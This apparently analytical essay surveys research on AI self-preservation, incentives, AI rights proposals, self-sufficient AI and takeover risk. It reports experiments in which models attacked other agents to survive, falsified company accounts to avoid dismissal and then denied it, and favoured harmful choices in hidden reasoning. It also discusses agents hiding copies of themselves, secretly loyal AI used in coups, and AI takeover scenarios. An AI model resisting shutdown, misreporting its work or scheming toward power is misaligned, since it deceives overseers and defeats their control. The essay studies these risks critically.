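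*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents write their own fishing laws as short programs and vote on them. The laws could fine an agent, move resources between agents or expel one. In the hardest setting, the lake could not feed all five. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that expelled members, but voted them down. They sacrificed one another and themselves while expressing ethical concern, and the researchers could steer how willing they were to make these sacrifices. If a change in instructions can make an agent volunteer to be cut off, nobody can rely on its fear of being cut off to restrain it.

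### Agents under threat

Other researchers have put models at risk of running out of energy. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put two agents next to each other on a grid with no food. Each started with 20 units of energy, lost one or two at every step, and died at zero. An agent could share its energy or attack, which killed the other agent and gave its energy to the attacker. The prompt described these rules without telling the agents to survive.

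GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the prompt called the situation a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials with either wording. GPT-4.1 never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. These rates are all multiples of one sixth, so each model probably had only six trials per wording, and a difference of one or two trials means little. The fall in GPT-4o's attacks, from five in six to one in six, is less likely to be due to chance.

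Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, tested a threat closer to the kind an employee faces. They gave a model the job of reporting a company's accounts to its board, warned it that it would be dismissed after consecutive losses, and told it that its work might not be fully monitored. The company made profits for two years and then losses for three. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 each went through this scenario five times. None of them faked a report in the profitable years. By the third year of losses, the models reported false profits in 40 to 80 per cent of runs, often overwriting the raw data as well. All except GLM-4.5 denied changing the data even when the researchers showed them the evidence.

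Testing whether the threat caused the fraud would also require loss-making years in which the model faced no threat of dismissal, since it might disguise bad news just to please the board. If the threat did cause the fraud, the threat was badly designed, because the board would dismiss the model for poor results but was unlikely to catch it lying. Lying therefore protected the model's position. Human managers falsify accounts for the same reason. The risk of losing something restrains a person or an AI agent only when misconduct makes the loss more likely.

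Lu and colleagues also built 1,000 cases in which a model had to choose between behaving ethically and avoiding its own shutdown. The model wrote one thought to show users and a hidden "inner thought", and made a choice in each. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 1 per cent of its public answers and 93 per cent of its hidden ones. For Claude Opus 4.1 the figures were 1.5 and 2.9 per cent, and it refused about a third of the cases. Asking a model for a hidden thought is close to asking it to play a villain, so some models may have been playing a role.

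Imitation is a serious alternative explanation for most of these results. Models learn from text in which people plead for their lives, and *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) argues that models recombine such text when they talk about self-preservation. In its tests, longer prompts increased this talk in 10 of 12 models, while prompts with tighter constraints suppressed it in most of the models. Several studies have found models resisting shutdown in staged scenarios, but *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that the models could have been role-playing or following instructions.

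Deterrence depends less on where the behaviour comes from than on how reliable it is. A model that always imitated a clerk afraid of losing a job would be as careful as the clerk. But if the fear depends on whether the prompt mentions a game, an operator cannot count on it, and anyone who writes the prompt can remove it.

### Giving agents something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose using the law to give AI systems something to lose. Their proposal covers systems that can plan strategically, have goals their owners do not share, and have some chance of escaping human control. The law treats such a system as property, so its owner may retrain it, take everything it earns or delete it. An AI that already expects this has little to fear from further punishment.

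Their first model treats humans and AIs as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. Humans can attack by, for example, switching the AI off or retraining it, while an AI attacks by trying to disempower humans permanently.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

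This is a one-round prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. A treaty would not help, because no court would remain to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein think a bare right not to be switched off would not reliably help either. That right would benefit the AI only at the owner's expense, so the AI would have reason to doubt that humans would keep honouring it.

They would instead let AIs make enforceable contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them, as corporations already can. Under a contract, an AI could do work, such as designing a vaccine, in return for compute to use as it likes. Without property rights, the AI's owner could confiscate the payment, and without the right to sue, an offer might amount to a threat. A court can enforce these small bargains but could never enforce a treaty.

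In Salib and Goldstein's second model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack wins 5,000 but ends trade permanently. After 1,667 trades, cooperation has earned more than an attack would have. The model leaves out discounting, which they say would generally just increase the number of trades required. But if the discounting is steep enough, no number of trades is enough. An endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth 3/(1 − δ) today, where δ is the discount factor per trade, and this exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. The chance that trade will end, for whatever reason, must therefore stay below 6 in 10,000 per trade. A patient AI that traded every day could meet this condition. An agent that expected to be replaced in a week would need about 240 trades a day just to reach 1,667. The payoffs are invented, but agents with short lives have much less to lose by attacking.

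Even in the version of the game with rights, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a player who expects an attack does best by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein hope the law would signal each side's intention to cooperate, but that works only if each side believes the signal.

Rights would also make milder penalties possible. A court could fine an AI or bar it from a line of business, just as authorities can take away a dishonest lawyer's licence. Qu and colleagues suggest that agents post a bond, which would work in a similar way on a smaller scale.

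### Objections to the rights proposal

A stake gives an agent a reason to behave, but also a reason to protect itself. In the earlier example, a future worth 190 and an even chance of being cut off deterred gains of up to 95. If the operator planned to replace the agent with a better version, and the agent had an even chance of successfully hiding a copy of itself, the attempt would also be worth 95 to the agent. A larger stake strengthens both incentives equally.

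The second incentive is especially awkward because developers routinely retire models that have done nothing wrong. A law that allowed shutdown only after misconduct would give agents a reason to behave well, but it would also stop operators from correcting a faulty agent that obeys the law.

Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI with goals of its own would resist shutdown anyway, so rights would at worst delay a conflict that was already coming. This is persuasive if the agent already has lasting goals. If it doesn't, property could give it a new reason to avoid shutdown. The experiments don't settle whether current models have lasting goals, and the models' apparent concern for survival often changes with the wording of a prompt.

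They would also attach duties to the rights. An AI could not improve its own abilities without human oversight, and might have to log its compute use. They would not give it a right to reproduce or a general right to privacy, because copying and secrecy could upset the balance that makes trade attractive. Penalties would depend on how much harder an offence made the AI to govern, since a forbidden upgrade may harm nobody at the time.

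All of this depends on courts that can compel the AI. A court can fine an agent whose money is in a bank, but it can't easily collect from one that holds its own keys and runs on twenty hosts in different countries. If the agent has copies, the court must also decide which of them owes the money, and *How to Count AIs* treats that kind of identity problem as unsolved. Contracts also help make an AI rich, and a rich enough AI might buy its way out of the courts' reach. Salib and Goldstein accept this danger. Their legal stake therefore needs protection from outside the law, and besides legal limits they suggest defences that would give an AI more to lose by attacking, such as an off switch that works only some of the time or a way to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency.

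Rights also do little to deter secret offences. They raise v, but an agent that expects to steal undetected still gains from stealing, and the right to own property gives it a way to hold the proceeds.

Giving AIs rights might not affect agents of ordinary ability. Salib and Goldstein expect rights to make little difference to AIs that humans can reliably control, including present systems. They also expect no benefit from giving rights to AIs that can overpower humanity at will, in which case "we are dead either way". An agent of ordinary ability is controllable if it runs only on its operator's servers, but may not be if it can hide copies of itself.

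### An agent with no stake

The opposite design is an agent that has nothing to lose and doesn't mind being stopped. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it is willing to let people correct it, modify it or shut it down. They proposed corrigibility as a design target in response to predictions like Omohundro's. Such an agent could still work hard at booking a venue, but its designers would have to make sure it didn't treat being stopped as a failure to avoid. Otherwise, the unfinished booking would give it a reason to resist.

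| Situation | Agent with a stake and legal rights | Agent with no stake |
|---|---|---|
| A customer threatens to stop buying | May behave better to keep the income | Threat has no effect on the agent, though it may move the operator |
| The operator wants to retrain it | May resist, or demand compensation | Accepts |
| The operator orders a fraud | May refuse, if it would lose more than it gains | Complies, unless its training makes it refuse |
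| It escapes its operator's control | Courts and trading partners can still influence it, if they can reach it | Nobody has anything to threaten it with, though it has no reason of its own to stay free |

An agent with nothing to lose suits a careful, honest operator. All the restraint has to come from that operator and from the values the developer trained into the agent. A dishonest operator, or someone who steals the model's weights, gets an accomplice that, unlike a human, has no fear of prison or any other punishment. The rights proposal protects better against a bad operator, because a court or a customer can appeal to the agent's own interests, but worse against a badly made agent, whose interests may be the problem.

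Agents of ordinary ability seem safer with no stake, as long as their operators can still stop them. If such an agent has harmful aims, its operator can correct it without resistance, whereas an agent with property and a long future would have reasons to prevent the correction. Giving agents no stake makes monitoring and the operator's liability more important, because nobody else can deter an agent with nothing to lose.

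However, developers may not get the agent they intended. Fine-tuning can teach a model to argue for its own survival, and an instruction about dismissal may have been enough to make agents that had kept accurate books falsify them. Operators who want an agent with no stake will therefore have to test for this, using several different wordings. A single test that described the situation as a game would have made GPT-4o look far more peaceful than it was.

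## Dependence between AI as a whole and human society

Every AI agent, even one with nothing to lose, needs chips that people make, buildings that people maintain and electricity from power stations that people repair. If everyone stopped working tomorrow, the power would soon fail and all the agents would stop. A single agent can move to another host, but there is no other species that could do this work for AI as a whole.

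In that sense AI needs human society as much as a person needs food. How much this restrains AI depends on how long the need lasts and whether it gives individual agents a reason to behave well. People who use AI also need other people, and AI may free them from that need before it stops needing human society.

### What AI would have to do for itself

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, described a self-sufficient AI population in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. It would consist of AI systems and their supporting machinery, and the systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely if everyone suddenly died. This is a much higher bar than self-sovereignty, since a self-sovereign agent still rents its machines from companies whose human staff keep them running.

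If humans were gone, the AIs would first have to keep the power on, using robots to repair the grid, cooling systems and buildings as they wore out. For a while they could run more copies of themselves on the same chips by making their software more efficient. After that they would need more chips, so robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers with lithography machines, and build more data centres and power stations. To keep growing, the AIs would also have to replace whatever ran short and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

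Cotra's definition depends on what companies have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI that knew how to run a power station would not meet the definition if people still ran all the power stations, because it would have no robots in place when those people died. She expects the gap between ability and use to last no more than a couple of years, since AI companies and chipmakers are eager to automate their own work and few regulations stop them.

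### The debate over how soon

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026) is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, about Cotra's forecast for self-sufficient AI. Cotra thinks such AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. They disagree on four main points.

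| Question | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| What holds humanoid robots back? | Probably their software more than their bodies | Hands, balance, battery life and repair |
| What about know-how that nobody has written down? | Companies will train AI on it, or AI will work it out by trial and error | Recovering it could take decades |
| Where will automation stop? | General-purpose robots will take over the remaining jobs | For a long time, machines will do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and people the rest |
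| How many people will a mostly automated AI industry need? | Possibly only thousands | Far more than thousands, perhaps millions |

A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift an egg without crushing it. Robots still struggle to pick things up, though they can already dance, which is hard for people but mostly a matter of physics. Lee thinks today's machines are nowhere near the human body in touch and dexterity. Cotra agrees that the humanoid robots factories now make, perhaps 10,000 a year, are not very useful. But she suspects that the main problem is their software, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could make many existing robots useful at once.

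The number of robots working on any given day depends on repair. If factories make 10,000 humanoids this year and double their output every year, they will have made about 10 million after ten years. If each robot lasts for decades, nearly all of those will be working. If each one breaks after a week and costs too much to fix, only about 100,000 will be working. Both debaters accept that steady doubling is easy to project once it starts, but they disagree about whether it has started, because Lee doubts that robots with poor hands and frequent breakdowns count.

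Lee also relies on his experience of machines that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's simple delivery robots. They worked, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company is far bigger now, but its robots are not everywhere. He suspects the reasons are the engineering needed to make them reliable, the human labour they still need and thin profits. Waymo's self-driving cars handled about 99 per cent of cases ten years ago, but it proved very hard to predict how long the rest would take. This record is a good reason to distrust short forecasts about robots. However, it comes from years when people did nearly all the engineering, and Cotra's forecast assumes that far more capable AI will help to automate the physical and software work together.

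Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of specialists in Taiwan have unwritten knowledge, such as which setting stops one particular machine from malfunctioning. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these tasks because it is profitable. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is already struggling to meet demand from AI companies, and she expects the shortage to get worse. Lee is not sure that labour limits a chip factory's output, since he assumes the owners have already automated most of the routine work. Cotra also expects AI to learn unfamiliar jobs as a newcomer would, from textbooks and practice, doing them badly at first. If all human workers suddenly disappeared, AI would have to learn these jobs before the existing chips and power lines wore out.

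The number of people AI still needs matters most for how much dependence restrains it. Cotra guesses it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee does not dispute this. Cotra thinks millions of robots might one day need only thousands of human helpers, who could wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions without special training. Lee thinks the number would be much higher because the remaining jobs are scattered. Someone has to climb the telephone pole, crawl under the floor to connect a cable, or be at a particular mine in Chile when the machine there jams.

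Tens of millions of people in many countries are hard to threaten or bribe, but they would also find it very hard to stop work together. Threats, bribes and a joint stoppage would all be easier with a few thousand. Cotra says that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few people who were forced to help, or wanted to, could be enough for an AI takeover. So the protection could become very weak long before the number reaches zero. Lee's argument about the last one per cent is a strong objection to Cotra's date for full self-sufficiency, but a much weaker one to the worry that only a small group will remain.

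Cotra adds that AI might not need humanoid robots. Systems far more intelligent than people might direct laboratory work to create tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades. For the next two or three years, both would watch the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids that factories make. Lee would pay particular attention to cost and ease of repair. If robotics advanced quickly but factories made few humanoids, he would see that as a sign that people will remain essential. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain from mine to data centre, count the people it needs and track how that number changes.

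### Why a shared need restrains no single agent

Even now, when AI depends on human society the most, that dependence gives a single agent almost no reason to behave. One agent's theft of $100 does not close a chip factory. Suppose there are ten million agents, each with a future worth $190 to it, and one such theft raises the chance that people will shut down all AI by one in a million. On average, the theft costs the agents as a group $1,900, nineteen times what the thief gains. The thief's own share of that loss is about a fiftieth of a cent, so stealing is profitable for the thief and for every other agent that makes the same calculation. The agents sharing a lake in the fishing experiments faced the same problem, but there were five of them instead of ten million.

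The same is true of people. Humanity cannot live without farmers, but that did not stop Christopher Knight from stealing food from other people's kitchens. Dependence restrains a person when somebody can refuse that person in particular, as a Ju/'hoansi camp or a bank can.

The people who supply AI as a whole cannot refuse to supply only the dishonest agents. A quartz miner has no idea which agents will run on the finished chips. A strike by the whole industry would affect honest and dishonest agents alike, and it would take effect slowly because chips already in data centres would keep working. Power workers could act much faster, but they would also cut off power to hospitals. Hosts and operators can stop a particular agent, but their control over it has the gaps already described.

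Governments can act more broadly, as when a June order took two Anthropic models offline. The threat of such an order might influence the company, but it would restrain an agent only if the agent cared about all the others that would lose access.

The shared need restrains AI agents more when many of them act as one, for example because they are copies of one model with a common goal. The group then suffers the consequences of what it does. Such a group would have a strong reason not to kill everyone because, as Cotra points out, AIs that did so before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. But this is a reason against only the most extreme act. The group could still force people to work for it. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while people still did the essential physical work.

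### Rulers who no longer need soldiers

A human ruler has always been in a similar position, needing the people under their command. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from this point in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody rules alone. Even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse an order.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace these people, and developers could make it loyal to one person.
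3. Some leaders will want AI that is loyal to them and will be in a position to get it.
4. A leader with such a workforce could seize or keep power even if nearly everyone else objected.

The first step has the most evidence behind it. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how military coups work. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so most of them will join whichever side they expect to win. The plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody contradicts them, others join and the claim becomes true, so a minority of the army can win. But the new rulers still need the rest of society, and Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so many people would not cooperate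 with it. In the United States, soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal to it, so a president would probably not get their help with a coup.

The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that one of them will refuse to take part or inform on the others. If a plot needs 50 people, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, there is only about an 8 per cent chance that nobody does. If obedient AI does the work of 45 of them, that chance rises to about 77 per cent. Real participants, such as soldiers, do not decide independently, because they watch what the others do, so the true figures could be higher or lower. But replacing people with such machines removes chances for somebody to say no, as when a manager no longer needs a clerk to falsify the books.

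Replacing workers with AI also removes witnesses. Building a private army takes many people a long time, so others would notice and stop it. Forethought describes a hypothetical company whose AI designs weapons and whose robots build them, with no employees who could tell anyone.

The head of an AI company could tell its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors until some of them ran military equipment. Researchers have already trained models to hide a purpose until they get a chance to act on it, though Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to find. Davidson told Filan that a coup could succeed if 10 per cent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Systems that stayed neutral when in doubt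 would therefore help the plotter, even though neutrality sounds safe.

A few people could also gain sole access to the most capable AI. A head of state might use it to plan a campaign against the courts and the legislature, or to hack into other people's military robots. Forethought thinks the number of leading AI projects may shrink as costs rise, which would give fewer people this access.

The third step of the argument is the most open to doubt. Forethought concedes that AI systems will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and that there will probably be pressure to make them follow the law, especially in the armed forces. Its reasons for worry are plausible but speculative. Robots might be told to obey both the law and the commander-in-chief, but not which comes first, or they might be deployed in a hurry because of a war. Legislatures and generals have not yet made most of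 these choices.

The second step depends on timing. Forethought is considering AI that surpasses top human experts at things like strategy and weapons design and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. AI was a long way from this in April 2025. It has advanced quickly since, but Lee's doubts about hands and repair also apply to robot soldiers. They apply less to armed drones, which don't need hands. A ruler might therefore be able to do without soldiers well before AI can do without human mechanics. The mechanics could still refuse to work, but if the drones kept flying for a month, their refusal would restrain the ruler much less than soldiers refusing to fire.

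Most of Forethought's remedies would restore the possibility of refusal. Different officers would command separate groups of weapons, so nobody could direct enough of them to stage a coup. Armed forces would buy AI from several independent suppliers. The AI itself would refuse unlawful orders, even from a legitimate commander, and people would hold an off switch that did not depend on the AI's judgement. A more speculative rule would bar autonomous weapons from firing on citizens at home and leave human troops to deal with any human uprising.

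These measures conflict somewhat with the idea of an agent that has no stake, because an agent that accepts any instruction is the kind of soldier a usurper would want. Forethought's model soldier would refuse some orders, so its restraint would come from something like conscience, which developers would have to get right. Forethought also admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. It hopes that removing them would be difficult, partly because others would resist, and that people who would seize power only if it were easy would never get the chance.

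### Economies, states and culture without people

A society could also stop needing its people without anyone plotting it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures broadly serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems need people to function, so they have to keep them reasonably well fed, educated and cooperative. AI that does the work better and more cheaply would remove that need, and they expect people's deliberate control to weaken with it.

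In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Most people can buy things because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work, the money would go mainly to the owners of AI, and perhaps to AI systems themselves. Firms that kept people in charge would lose customers to firms that did not, so this could happen without anyone meaning harm. In a milder version of this future, people are richer than today but no longer decide much. In a harsher version, AI companies outbid them for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities even though the economy is growing fast.

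States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this is a large part of why governments built schools and extended the vote. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, which were democracies two generations after their autocrats invested in education. Governments that live on oil money, by contrast, tax their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. AI police could also carry out orders that human police would refuse.

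Culture has also depended on people, because ideas spread from one person to another. A belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. Now AI can spread ideas too. In early 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing sometimes behaved as a moody, occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, and the posts ended up in the text that companies use to train new models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out Sydney in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that a pattern can persist because machines reproduce it easily, whether or not it benefits people.

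Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't count on one part of society to correct another. Suppose that AI took most jobs and the government taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income. The payments would replace lost wages, but citizens would depend on the government far more than it depended on them. In Emerson's terms, the government would gain power over them. Companies would also spend part of their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

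The weakest part of the argument is the claim that deliberate control will fade as people are needed less. Votes and laws do not stop working as soon as a government finds another source of income. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, though its democracy was already well established. The comparison with oil states therefore makes the danger plausible where institutions are weak, but leaves it uncertain where they are strong.

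Another weakness in the argument is that a falling share of the work doesn't always mean a loss of power, because people who do little of the work may still be hard to replace. If Lee is right that machines will do 99 per cent of many jobs and people the last one per cent, those people could stop everything by striking, even if their wages were a tiny part of the economy. But their employers could still hire others, and people without such jobs couldn't threaten to strike. So most people could lose their bargaining power while some kept a good deal of it, and only something close to Cotra's self-sufficient AI would take it from everybody.

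Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) makes a more general critique. He credits scenarios of this kind with bringing economics, politics and culture into the study of AI risk, but thinks they treat technology as acting and society as reacting. In his reading, every feedback loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe makes the problem worse, and none includes people noticing the danger, organising and pushing back. He considers this implausible because history is full of movements, conflicts and reversals. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

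Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what happens. If enough customers believe that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, the belief that AI is about to displace everyone could lead to strikes, new laws or violence long before AI could do so. He calls such a break in social life a social singularity. The possibility of such a break makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but the conflict could itself do serious damage.

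His objection is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and argue that economic pressure would turn governments and culture in AI's favour. That explains why resistance might fail, but it does not show that it would. Customers, banks and governments have already pushed back against AI in 2026, as the blocking of shopping agents and the June order show. Successful pushback becomes harder to organise as companies rely less on human workers and governments rely less on human taxpayers.

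### Law, trade and orangutans

A more optimistic view is that laws, trading partners and rivals would restrain AIs as they now restrain powerful people. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who fear an AI coup wrongly treat a billion copies of a model as one actor. A coup is hard because many parties have to coordinate, avoid detection and keep control afterwards, and he thinks AIs would face these difficulties too. In 2024, he wrote in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that probably no single AI would ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expected AIs with goals of their own to join society and campaign for legal rights instead. *Consider granting AIs freedom* likewise argues that AIs too weak to take over would be more likely to seek some form of autonomy than to start a revolution.

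Barnett expects ordinary people to lose control and become economically obsolete, as most wealth and influence passes to AIs and to people who have enhanced their own minds. But he expects this to happen peacefully, and compares ordinary people to retirees, who live by trading their property and pensions rather than their labour.

AIs may be able to coordinate more easily than people can. A company can put one model into a million jobs, and the copies would start with nearly the same values and skills. Plotters in an army have to guess what their colleagues will do, while a copy can get a good idea of what other copies will do by considering what it would do itself. But the collusion among OpenAI's models fell far short of overthrowing a government, and copies with different tasks and owners may well come into conflict. Rivalry among AIs would restrain any one of them that tried to take over,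 but it would protect people only if enough of the rivals wanted people protected.

Trade protects people less than it seems to. Two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. This guarantees that some wage exists at which it pays to hire a person, but not that the person can live on it. Suppose a human worker makes 10 parts a day, and an AI-run machine makes 1,000 and costs $20 a day to run. The machine makes each part for two cents, so nobody will pay the worker more than 20 cents a day. If food costs $5 a day, the worker cannot live on this wage. Human wages would stay higher if chips or electricity were scarce enough to make the machines expensive, or if customers insisted on human work, but neither condition is certain to last.

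The strongest reply to the optimists is a comparison with orangutans. Humans have gained enormously from voluntary dealings with one another, but orangutans have gained nothing because they take no part in them. Nobody hires orangutans, even though they can do things that people cannot. All three remaining species are critically endangered, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). People had uses for the forest, and orangutans had nothing to sell and no way to object, so this happened without any hatred of them. If AIs came to need people as little as people need orangutans, a rule that all dealings must be voluntary might protect people no better than it has protected orangutans.

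The orangutan comparison fits a world of self-sufficient AI much better than the present one. Orangutans never made the laws that people live under and could never turn people off, whereas humans own the chips and can read and sign a contract, and AI learns from human writing. The animals that people do need are not an encouraging example either. Farmers need cattle and make sure there are plenty of them, but Kulveit and colleagues use industrial cattle farming to illustrate how a system could feed and house people who neither understand nor control it.

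If people no longer had work to sell, they would depend on AIs respecting human property. The retired people Barnett describes are safe partly because those who pay for pensions expect to need them one day, which AIs would not. AIs that owned property would have some reason to uphold property law, since a rule that let anyone rob humans might later let someone rob AIs. But lawmakers can change the law to suit the strong. In eighteenth-century England, Parliament passed thousands of acts that let landowners fence off land where villagers had grazed their animals for generations. Those villagers could still sell their labour, but people whose work nobody needed could not.
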